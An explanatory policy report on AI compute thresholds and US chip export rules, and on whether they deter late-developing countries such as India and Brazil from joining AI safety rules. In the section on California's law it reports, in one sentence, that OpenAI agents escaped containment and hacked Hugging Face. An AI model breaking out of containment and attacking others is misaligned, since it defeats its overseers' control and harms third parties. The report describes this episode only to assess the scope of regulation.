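# Do compute thresholds in AI safety rules deter late-developing states from joining?

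## What are compute thresholds, and what would it mean for them to deter a country?

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and the word also covers the chips that supply it. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. Legislators have written thresholds into AI safety rules, and researchers have proposed stricter ones for a future treaty. The United States also uses amounts of compute to decide how many AI chips other countries may buy. A country that is still building its first large data centres might see any of these thresholds as a limit on how far it may develop, and stay out of shared rules for that reason. Whether it does depends a good deal on the kind of threshold.

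### Counting compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020 that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Reaching it would take about 53,000 of these chips running at peak speed for a week, or about 4,000 for three months. In practice it would take more, because no data centre keeps its chips at peak speed for that long.

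Because export rules apply to hardware, US rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For the A100 that is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a law firm's summary of one such rule, reports that US officials will consider sales to China case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory speed. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. TPP also adds up across chips, and the US regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces require applicants for an export licence to state the combined TPP of the AI chips in the order.

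Researchers who compare countries or companies mostly use a measure that is easier to grasp, the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mix of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks AI trends, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These are rated speeds, and real performance can differ. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

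### Why regulators count it

Regulators who want to catch dangerous models early can use compute, because a developer can estimate how much training will take before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. The company that supplies the chips can check the total afterwards without learning the developer's secrets.

Compute is also a rough indicator of capability. Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as its compute, data and size grow, but its abilities improve less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Better algorithms further weaken the link between compute and capability by letting developers reach the same ability with less compute. The same article cites estimates that these improvements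 were worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months. Stanford HAI gives the more recent example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, whose developers curated their data to match xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

For these reasons, Heim and Koessler want to use a threshold as a first filter. A model that crosses it should receive scrutiny, and tests should then determine which safeguards the model needs.

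Heim and Koessler list another advantage of compute thresholds. Training compute costs money, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. For the same reason, it leaves most countries unaffected for now. But as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, less wealthy developers will cross a fixed threshold. Regulators might raise it to spare them, or lower it because models below it have become more capable. Heim and Koessler find arguments for both, so a government planning a data centre for 2030 can't be sure where the threshold will be.

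### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | The developer of the model | The developer must notify a regulator, run tests or keep records, and may go ahead |
| Licensing threshold | The developer, or the operator of the data centre | Work may start only after an authority gives permission |
| Compute cap | The developer or operator, and under a treaty the state that polices them | The activity is illegal |
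| Chip export tier | The seller, under the exporting state's law | The seller needs a licence, must impose conditions on the buyer, or may not sell |

The EU's AI Act sets a reporting threshold of 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, set one of 10^26. Licensing thresholds and caps on training exist mostly in proposals.

A chip export tier is a group of countries to which an exporting state applies the same conditions for buying AI chips, and it works differently from the other three. The main example is the US AI Diffusion Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025). According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a briefing by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule let limited amounts of compute flow to any country not under an arms embargo and offered companies a special authorisation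 to build data centres in named locations. The rule placed duties on sellers and on the companies that wanted the chips. The buyer's government had no obligations under the rule and no vote on it, but the rule could still leave a planned data centre in its country without chips.

Safety thresholds and export tiers also differ in purpose. The thresholds identify models that deserve a closer look, wherever their developers are based, while the tiers are meant to control who obtains the hardware. A finance minister who sees both as numbers of chips or operations set in Washington or Brussels may not care much about the distinction, and it is unclear how many governments make it.

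### Who has compute

A late-developing state is one that does little or no frontier AI training (training of models near the limit of current ability) today and has a public programme to build domestic compute. The definition does not depend on income. It excludes countries without such a programme because they have no plans that a threshold could interfere with.

The location of the chips matters because a state can most easily enforce its rules on machines inside its own borders. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) made the first attempt to map them in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer interfaces of six leading cloud companies, three American (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) and three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent). For every cloud region, meaning a cluster of linked data centres near a named city, they recorded which of five types of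 Nvidia chip a customer could rent. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips, and almost half of those were in China (27) or the United States (22).

The study then sorted countries by the best chip available to rent there. Seventeen countries had A100s or H100s, which suit the training of new models, and these form the "Compute North". Only the United States and the Netherlands had the H100, then the most powerful chip. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had nothing better than the V100 from 2017, which is good enough to run finished models. The great majority of the world's countries had no such chips for rent and form the "Compute Desert".

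The census counts a region with a few dozen A100s the same as a region with thousands, a major limitation that Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves out Google's own chips, private company clusters and government machines. The ten experts they interviewed thought that counting chips would probably widen the gaps between countries, and newer figures support this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. China, which has the most regions on the 2023 map, therefore received about a seventh as much as the United States, and the rest of the world received about 18% of the total.

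There is little sign that AI computing capacity will become more evenly spread soon. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the United States' share of the world's AI data centre capacity, measured in electricity, at 67% in 2024 and projects 73% in 2030. It also projects that the ten largest national markets will together hold 93% in 2030, leaving roughly 3.4 gigawatts for all other countries. Texas alone had 1.9 gigawatts in 2024.

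A country also does not necessarily control the data centres on its soil. The Decoder reported a later count by the Oxford team, in which American companies ran 87 AI hubs around the world, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) covers the whole AI supply chain and separates the positions held by a country's companies from those located on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions tracked, while Swiss territory hosts one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam hold one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four.

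The categories of the 2023 map do not match late-developing status. India is in the Compute North because of a single region with A100s. Saudi Arabia is in the South. The United Arab Emirates is in the Desert, although Lehdonvirta and colleagues name it among the governments with industrial policies to secure compute. Three wealthy partners of the United States are also spread across the categories, with Singapore in the North, Switzerland in the South and Poland in the Desert. This report later uses these three as comparison cases because US chip rules have limited them too. Their reactions help to show whether resentment of a chip limit is related to being a latecomer.

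### Three acts that get called joining

Diplomats and journalists speak loosely of countries "signing up" to AI rules, and the phrase covers three acts with very different costs.

Strictly speaking, a state joins only by becoming a party to a treaty. It then owes duties to other states, usually submits to some form of verification, and cannot change the thresholds alone. No treaty with a compute threshold is open to join yet.

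A parliament can also copy a threshold, such as the EU's 10^25, into domestic law. The law binds companies under its own jurisdiction, and the next parliament can raise the number or repeal it. A government willing to do this might still refuse the same number in a treaty, where other countries would have a say over changes.

A government, or a company on its territory, can also accept conditions when buying chips, such as security standards, limits on resale, and inspections by the seller's government. Acceptance shows that the buyer wanted the chips enough to agree, but it is little evidence of whether the buyer thinks the conditions are fair or would agree to them in a treaty.

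### What deterrence would require

A compute threshold deters a country from joining only if three conditions hold. First, the threshold binds the country now, or its government expects that it will. Second, the government sees the threshold as a capability cap, meaning it believes the threshold is intended to keep the country behind the leaders or will have that effect. Third, this belief changes what the government does. If any of these conditions fails, the country may still stay out, but for another reason.

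Whether a threshold would bind is the easiest link to check, because it is partly arithmetic. Good evidence would be a planned training run or data centre above the line, or an order for more chips than the country's allowance. Suppose a country's biggest training run used 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's line. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used by leading models grows about fourfold a year; at that pace the country would cross the line in a little over three years. Few latecomers could pay for that pace, however, and the threshold would not bind if some other obstacle stopped them well short of it. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper, models the trade in compute services across 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12–20%. The paper concludes that developing countries are held back as exporters by a lack of institutional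 credibility, meaning stable regulation, enforceable contracts and access to finance. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points to public debt, which leaves many governments little to spend on AI industry. Still, expectation is enough for this link, since a government may fear a limit it will never reach.

The best evidence that a government sees a particular compute threshold as a limit on its country's development would be an internal document describing it that way, followed by an official statement. General complaints about inequality in AI are much weaker evidence. For example, the NZ Herald reports alarm among some officials at how the need for compute has left them beholden to foreign companies and governments, and quotes Lehdonvirta comparing compute producers to oil producers. That worry is about who owns the machines, and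 it would exist even if no law mentioned FLOP. A government might also see a high reporting threshold as an exemption for its own small developers, or object only to the paperwork, and in either case it would not be treating the threshold as a limit on development. Anger at a chip export tier is evidence about safety thresholds only if the same government extends its objection to them.

The effect on a government's decision is the hardest part to show, since governments often protest against agreements and then sign them. Strong evidence would be a state that takes part in negotiations, then walks out and names the threshold as its reason, or one that holds out and joins only after the others raise the threshold or offer chips. A state that joins while still objecting to the threshold was not deterred by it. Neither was a state that would have refused even without a threshold, for example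 because of a quarrel with a neighbour. New suppliers make refusals harder to interpret. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) describes countries of the Global South gaining more choice of AI partners as China, India and the Gulf states expand what they offer. A government that can turn to another supplier has less to lose by refusing, so its refusal may be due as much to having that option as to fears about the threshold.

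There is no compute treaty yet for countries to refuse, so evidence on this last link has to come from chip deals, votes and statements in AI talks, and older agreements that limited a technology. Of these, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has the fullest record. It let five states keep nuclear weapons and required all other members to forgo them.

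## Do today's reporting thresholds bind a country that is building its own compute?

Today's thresholds mostly don't bind such a country, because the safety rules that count FLOP put duties on companies, not governments. A company in India or the Emirates comes under them only if it trains a very large model and then offers it in Europe, South Korea, California or, from January 2027, New York. If legislators lower the thresholds to keep up with better algorithms, the rules could cover more companies in countries now building their first large computing clusters, even if no legislature intends to target latecomers.

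### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest threshold, at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model above it carries "systemic risk", meaning dangers that could spread across the EU market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (partly by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. It may argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission may apply the same rules to a smaller model that looks dangerous enough. These duties apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, and a developer based elsewhere must appoint a representative inside the Union. The Act exempts military and national security systems and models built solely for research. It also doesn't cover models that nobody offers in Europe, so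 it wouldn't apply to a Brazilian ministry that trained a model for its own hospitals.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's reporting threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without reopening it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. France and Germany trail the United States and have AI companies they would like to see grow, so their complaint gives some idea of how a country in that position objects to a reporting threshold. Unlike governments outside the EU, however, they have votes in the Council.

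President Biden's 2023 order, revoked in January 2025, required companies planning to train models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training, security and safety test results. Owners of clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at rated speed, also had to report. The part that mattered most abroad told the department to write a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The department proposed that rule in January 2024. A latecomer renting chips from Amazon or Microsoft would have noticed it long before the 10^26 threshold.

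California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to a summary in the National Law Review, it covers any person who has trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold. It therefore applies wherever a company is headquartered, although in practice California can punish only companies that do business there. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The heavier duties, chiefly a public framework for managing catastrophic risks, fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, smaller developers owe a high-level report, and the bill prescribes no standard for these disclosures. Developers explain whether and how they deal with risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A Nairobi start-up with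 a 10^26 model would have to write such a report, which would cost little compared with the model.

The law is narrow in other ways. When OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the episode fell below the bar for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom now wants to go further. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies, outside testing throughout training and deployment, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors. These recommendations are not yet law, but a foreign official who suspects that reporting rules become limits could still point to them.

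New York's RAISE Act originally used two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. The final version adopts California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Developers must file disclosures, publish risk documents and report safety incidents, and the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that the most significant duties again fall on "large frontier developers". *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, addresses its advice to companies that do business in the state, so a model that never reaches New York customers should raise no issue there. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

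South Korea is the most interesting case for latecomers because it has a public programme to build its own clusters and national models. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the implementing decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. A model above the threshold is covered only if it also uses the most advanced technology and poses a serious risk to life, safety or basic rights. Its developer must then assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life, run a system for handling accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market, and foreign companies above certain sizes must name a local representative. Systems used only for defence or national security are exempt. Passing a domestic law is different from joining a treaty, but the Act shows that a government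 can want both national models and a compute threshold.

### How much machine it takes

An H100 is rated at about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, but in a real training run it sustains perhaps 4 × 10^14. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days. Ten thousand H100s would finish in about 29 days, and would need about 290 days for 10^26 FLOP.

India has machines on this scale or has ordered them. The government's IndiaAI Mission, which rents subsidised chips to start-ups and researchers, had about 38,000 chips of various makes by the end of 2025. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes a project from February 2026 in which G42, a state-owned Emirati technology group, will set up an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India with the American chip company Cerebras. The UAE is paying, and India's rules will govern the machine and its data. An exaflop is 10^18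 operations a second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, as is usual for AI machines, the supercomputer will have about the computing power of 8,000 H100s.

Microsoft said in November 2025 that its American export licences would bring its stock in the Emirates to the equivalent of about 82,000 A100s. Brazil is further behind. In its national AI plan, it promises 23 billion reais between 2024 and 2028 and one of the world's five fastest supercomputers. In 2022, before the plan, the state-controlled oil company Petrobras built one of Latin America's largest machines with about 2,000 A100s.

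| Machine, running at 40% of its rated speed | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 290 days |
| IndiaAI Mission, if all 38,000 chips were H100s in one cluster | 8 days | 76 days |
| India's planned 8-exaflop supercomputer | 36 days | 1 year |
| Microsoft's stock in the Emirates, as licensed by late 2025 | 11 days | 16 weeks |
| Petrobras's 2022 supercomputer | 15 months | 13 years |

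The row for the IndiaAI Mission is an upper bound that nobody will reach, since the chips are spread across many providers and some are less powerful. Even so, the hardware would let India cross the European threshold. The threshold in California, New York and South Korea is harder to reach, because a government would have to give its flagship machine to one developer for a year, and none is likely to do that.

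These countries have trained smaller models than their machines would allow. A common rule of thumb is that a model's training compute equals six times its parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text. Falcon 180B, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold. India's government gave Sarvam, a Bengaluru company, 4,096 H100s for six months to build a national language model. One uninterrupted run on that allocation would have used 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but Sarvam divided its effort between models. The larger of the two it released in February 2026 has 105 billion parameters. Even if it used every parameter on every token, it would have needed 16 trillion tokens to reach 10^25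 FLOP, and it would have needed more because its design uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. Brazil's best-documented effort is smaller still. In 2023, the company Maritaca AI built its first Sabiá models by continuing to train existing ones, including Meta's LLaMA, on Portuguese text, using 3% or less of the original compute.

The AI Act probably did not cause any of this. Falcon and Sabiá came out before the EU adopted it, and India's difficulties also have more ordinary causes. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (2026) describes Indian compute as severely underused at home, even at subsidised rates, and reports that attempts to build frontier models from scratch have run into major obstacles. The threshold is not holding back developers who cannot fill the chips they already have.

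This could change quickly, because investors have committed more than $300 billion to Indian data centres over the past year. Rhodium Group expects operating capacity to at least triple within three years, and a machine three times the size of the planned supercomputer would need about four months to perform 10^26 operations. But most of the new capacity will serve foreign cloud companies. Reporting thresholds apply to the developer, so Microsoft would file the report for a model it trained in Mumbai.

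### Crossing the line with someone else's compute

A latecomer with a few hundred chips might also cross a threshold by building on a model that a richer company has trained and given away, depending on how the law counts compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for counting it. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from general text. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

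According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change. On one reading, a company that adapts an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations must include all of them in its own total. Rhodium Group notes that Chinese models are attractive for India's national AI efforts, so Indian developers may well take this route. The law would matter only if they released the result in California, and a young company's revenue would be too low for the heavier tier of obligations.

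The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines largely close this route. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Sabiá's 3% is far below that.

### A fixed number and a moving frontier

So far the thresholds have mostly not applied to latecomers, because latecomers train small models. A fixed threshold will apply to them only once their own compute has grown, and by then the leaders may need far less compute to get the same result.

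Some leading AI models already fall below the compute thresholds in current rules. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, published data about the training of its Claude models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. California, New York and South Korea use that number to recognise a frontier model. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN added that the compute total includes reinforcement learning, and called the news very bad for agreements that depend on checking compute.

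Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed. "Most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5, took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that this year's better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three. If so, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it, and the threshold may still be roughly right for the most capable systems, though it plainly no longer covers many others that regulators would want to hear about.

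How long it stays there depends on how fast algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites the standard figure of about threefold, which is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and mostly covers pretraining. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16- to 60-fold and includes later training stages. That analysis follows the most efficient models of each period, so an average team should expect smaller gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more.

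A developer using all of India's planned supercomputer would need a year to train a model with 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the same capability would take 10^25 operations after about 15 months, and the developer could reach it in 36 days. That drop would take 25 months at threefold a year and ten months at sixteenfold. If California and South Korea still had their reporting threshold at 10^26 by then, the developer would not have to report a model as capable as those the law now covers. If they had lowered the threshold to 10^25 to keep pace, the developer would cross it within weeks of switching the machine on.

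A fixed compute threshold stops measuring danger as capabilities improve. If legislators lower it to keep up, it covers more countries each time, and an official in New Delhi could easily mistake the timing for an attempt to target India. A lower threshold does not formally favour the leading companies, since their models are above it too. But a big company spreads the cost of compliance over far more revenue, while a latecomer's first frontier model would come with enough duties to occupy a legal department. Those duties are a nuisance under a reporting threshold. Lowering the threshold would matter much more in the treaty drafts that cap compute, where crossing it is illegal.

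Efficiency gains are also partly outside latecomers' control. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubles every year. Countries with modest clusters will therefore invent few of the most compute-intensive improvements, though they can use whatever others publish.

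### Hooker's critique and what came after

In a 2024 essay, Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that governments' compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. No deployed model had yet passed the threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order, so the order relied on a guess about future models. Hooker thought the relation between compute and danger was too uncertain, and changing too fast, for a fixed number to track it. She recommended thresholds that change with the field, for example by covering only the top few percent of models in a given year, together with other measures of risk.

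Defenders of thresholds accepted much of this. Heim and Koessler already treated compute as only a first filter, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls for a way to update the number. California has since added an annual review. The state's technology department took comments until June 2026, and its *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, with recommendations on whether to change the definitions, is due by 1 January 2027. South Korea's additional tests and California's revenue test are also partial steps towards using more than one measure.

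Hooker's doubts about compute as a measure look stronger now than in 2024. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning. Thresholds that cover all stages of training count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but they cannot measure how much it improves a model's abilities.

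A threshold that covers only the top few percent of models would suit latecomers best. It rises as the leaders train larger models, so a country that stays behind them never reaches it. But it would also miss a dangerous model from a smaller developer, and the safety case for thresholds depends on catching such models. A revenue test is a cruder fix that could miss them too.

Two leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, are discussing measures that do not use FLOP. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set themselves common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026) agreed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for forecasting, but listed drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to Radar Digital, one is that developers might compensate with more reinforcement learning,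 which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what the finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors.

Both proposals concern the leading laboratories, and neither would bind a government. If regulators copied them, the rule would set no number of chips or operations that a finance minister could compare with a planned data centre, so it might be harder to see as a ceiling. A capability test would also reach a newcomer sooner. A company in São Paulo that matched a frontier model with a tenth of the compute could fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations, but under a capability test it would have the same obligations as Anthropic.

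## What do chip export tiers do to a country outside the top group?

Export rules can affect a latecomer much earlier than reporting thresholds do, because they can keep chips from reaching the country at all, whereas California's law applies once a developer starts to train a very large model. American rules matter most because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the US government claims authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department wrote a rule that gave most countries a fixed allowance of chips, but never enforced it. The current rule sets no national allowance. It requires US permission for sales to certain countries, but exempts American-owned buyers in five of them.

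### The national caps of January 2025

The allowance comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued it a week before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. These were mainly chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, a threshold that dates from 2023, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Officials would judge each application by the destination, the amount of compute and the security measures the buyer accepted. Exemptions and quotas then divided countries into three groups.

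The top group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 countries in western and northern Europe. Buyers there needed no licence, but the law firm Hogan Lovells reports that some had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to anyone outside the group, even by renting them out through the cloud. For orders above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the bureau had to receive the certificate before the first shipment. The exemption also depended on ownership, so the Paris subsidiary of an Indian company would not have qualified.

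At the other end, the bureau would normally refuse licences for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which the regulations call Country Group D:5. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) counts more than 20 of them, including China, Iran and North Korea.

The middle tier covered all countries outside the top and bottom tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts it at about 120 countries, and other counts run to about 150. It included India, Brazil, Indonesia and the Gulf states, but also Poland, Switzerland and Singapore, so it was not limited to poor or late-developing countries.

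A buyer in the middle group who wanted only a few chips could order them under an exemption. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a legal briefing, gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) per buyer in a calendar year. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is about 1,700 H100s. The exemption did not cover sales through distributors. Orders under it did not count towards any national total.

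Larger chip orders needed a licence, and most of these licences counted against a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes a presumption of approval for the middle group. Once a country had used up its allocation, the presumption changed to one of refusal. A government could double its allocation by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security.

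Companies could also get around the allocation by becoming validated end users, which the bureau vetted once and then allowed to import chips without a licence for each order. They had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, and report on their chips. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that the rule created two versions of this status. Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could apply for universal status, which let them build almost anywhere if they kept at least three quarters of their AI compute inside the top group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. Companies from the middle group could apply for national status, which allowed up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents over two years.

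The national cap of 50,000 chips was less restrictive than it sounds. Thirty buyers could each have bought 1,700 chips in a year, 51,000 in total, without any of those chips counting toward the cap. A single validated Brazilian company could have bought six times Brazil's cap. Even a cluster of 50,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two months, enough to cross every reporting threshold now in law.

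Still, the cap could have mattered to a country with a serious public programme. India's 38,000 subsidised chips and its planned supercomputer, equivalent to roughly 8,000 H100s, would have nearly used up the allocation if all the chips had been H100s bought under the rule, leaving little for private buyers. To buy more, Indian companies would have needed validation from Washington. The allocation was about 0.3% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide, while countries in the top group had no national cap.

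The Diffusion Rule also contained a training threshold. It required a licence to export the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed models if their training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The Biden administration issued both this rule and a reporting rule for developers that used the same number, so a government has some excuse for confusing safety thresholds with export controls.

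Sellers were due to start complying with the AI diffusion rule on 15 May 2025. That week the Trump administration told its enforcement officers to ignore the rule and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Industry and partner governments had protested against the rule's caps, which never took effect. In the following 18 months sellers still needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or parent in an arms-embargoed country, wherever the company operated. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that this older requirement still applied.

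### Licences for five countries

The replacement is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect without waiting for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

The new rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The stated reason is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up with buyers the United States wants to exclude, above all in China. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

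In these five countries, a seller needs no destination-based licence if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States, as long as the seller reports the sale. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that these filings are monthly.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule restores older licence requirements for three groups of countries: those under arms embargoes and two others that include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The exemption for American companies does not cover these countries, so an American cloud company that wants to build in the Emirates must still apply for a licence, as Microsoft did in 2025.

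India, Poland and Switzerland are on neither list. All three were in the middle group of the Diffusion Rule, and a seller can now ship them any number of chips without a licence, as long as the buyer has no owner or large customer from an embargoed country. The change is less welcome for Brazil and Singapore, which now face a licence requirement instead of a cap that nobody enforced.

Small buyers may have lost the most. The new rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including several of its licence exceptions. Morrison Foerster mentions only one surviving exception, which concerns chip manufacturing, so the exemption for orders of up to 1,700 H100s appears to be gone. If so, a university in São Paulo that wants 100 H100s now needs an American licence, which the 2025 Diffusion Rule would not have required even though it looked stricter.

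### Selling compute to Chinese companies

Another part of the November rule covers data centres anywhere, including in Germany and Japan, that sell computing power to companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries.

Until November, the US government did not treat sales of remote access to computing power as exports. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them from a data centre in Malaysia.

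A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP of compute to such companies. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. At 40% of their rated speed, these chips would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's reporting threshold, and more than ten years to reach California's. The limit keeps a customer well short of frontier training, at least on a single site.

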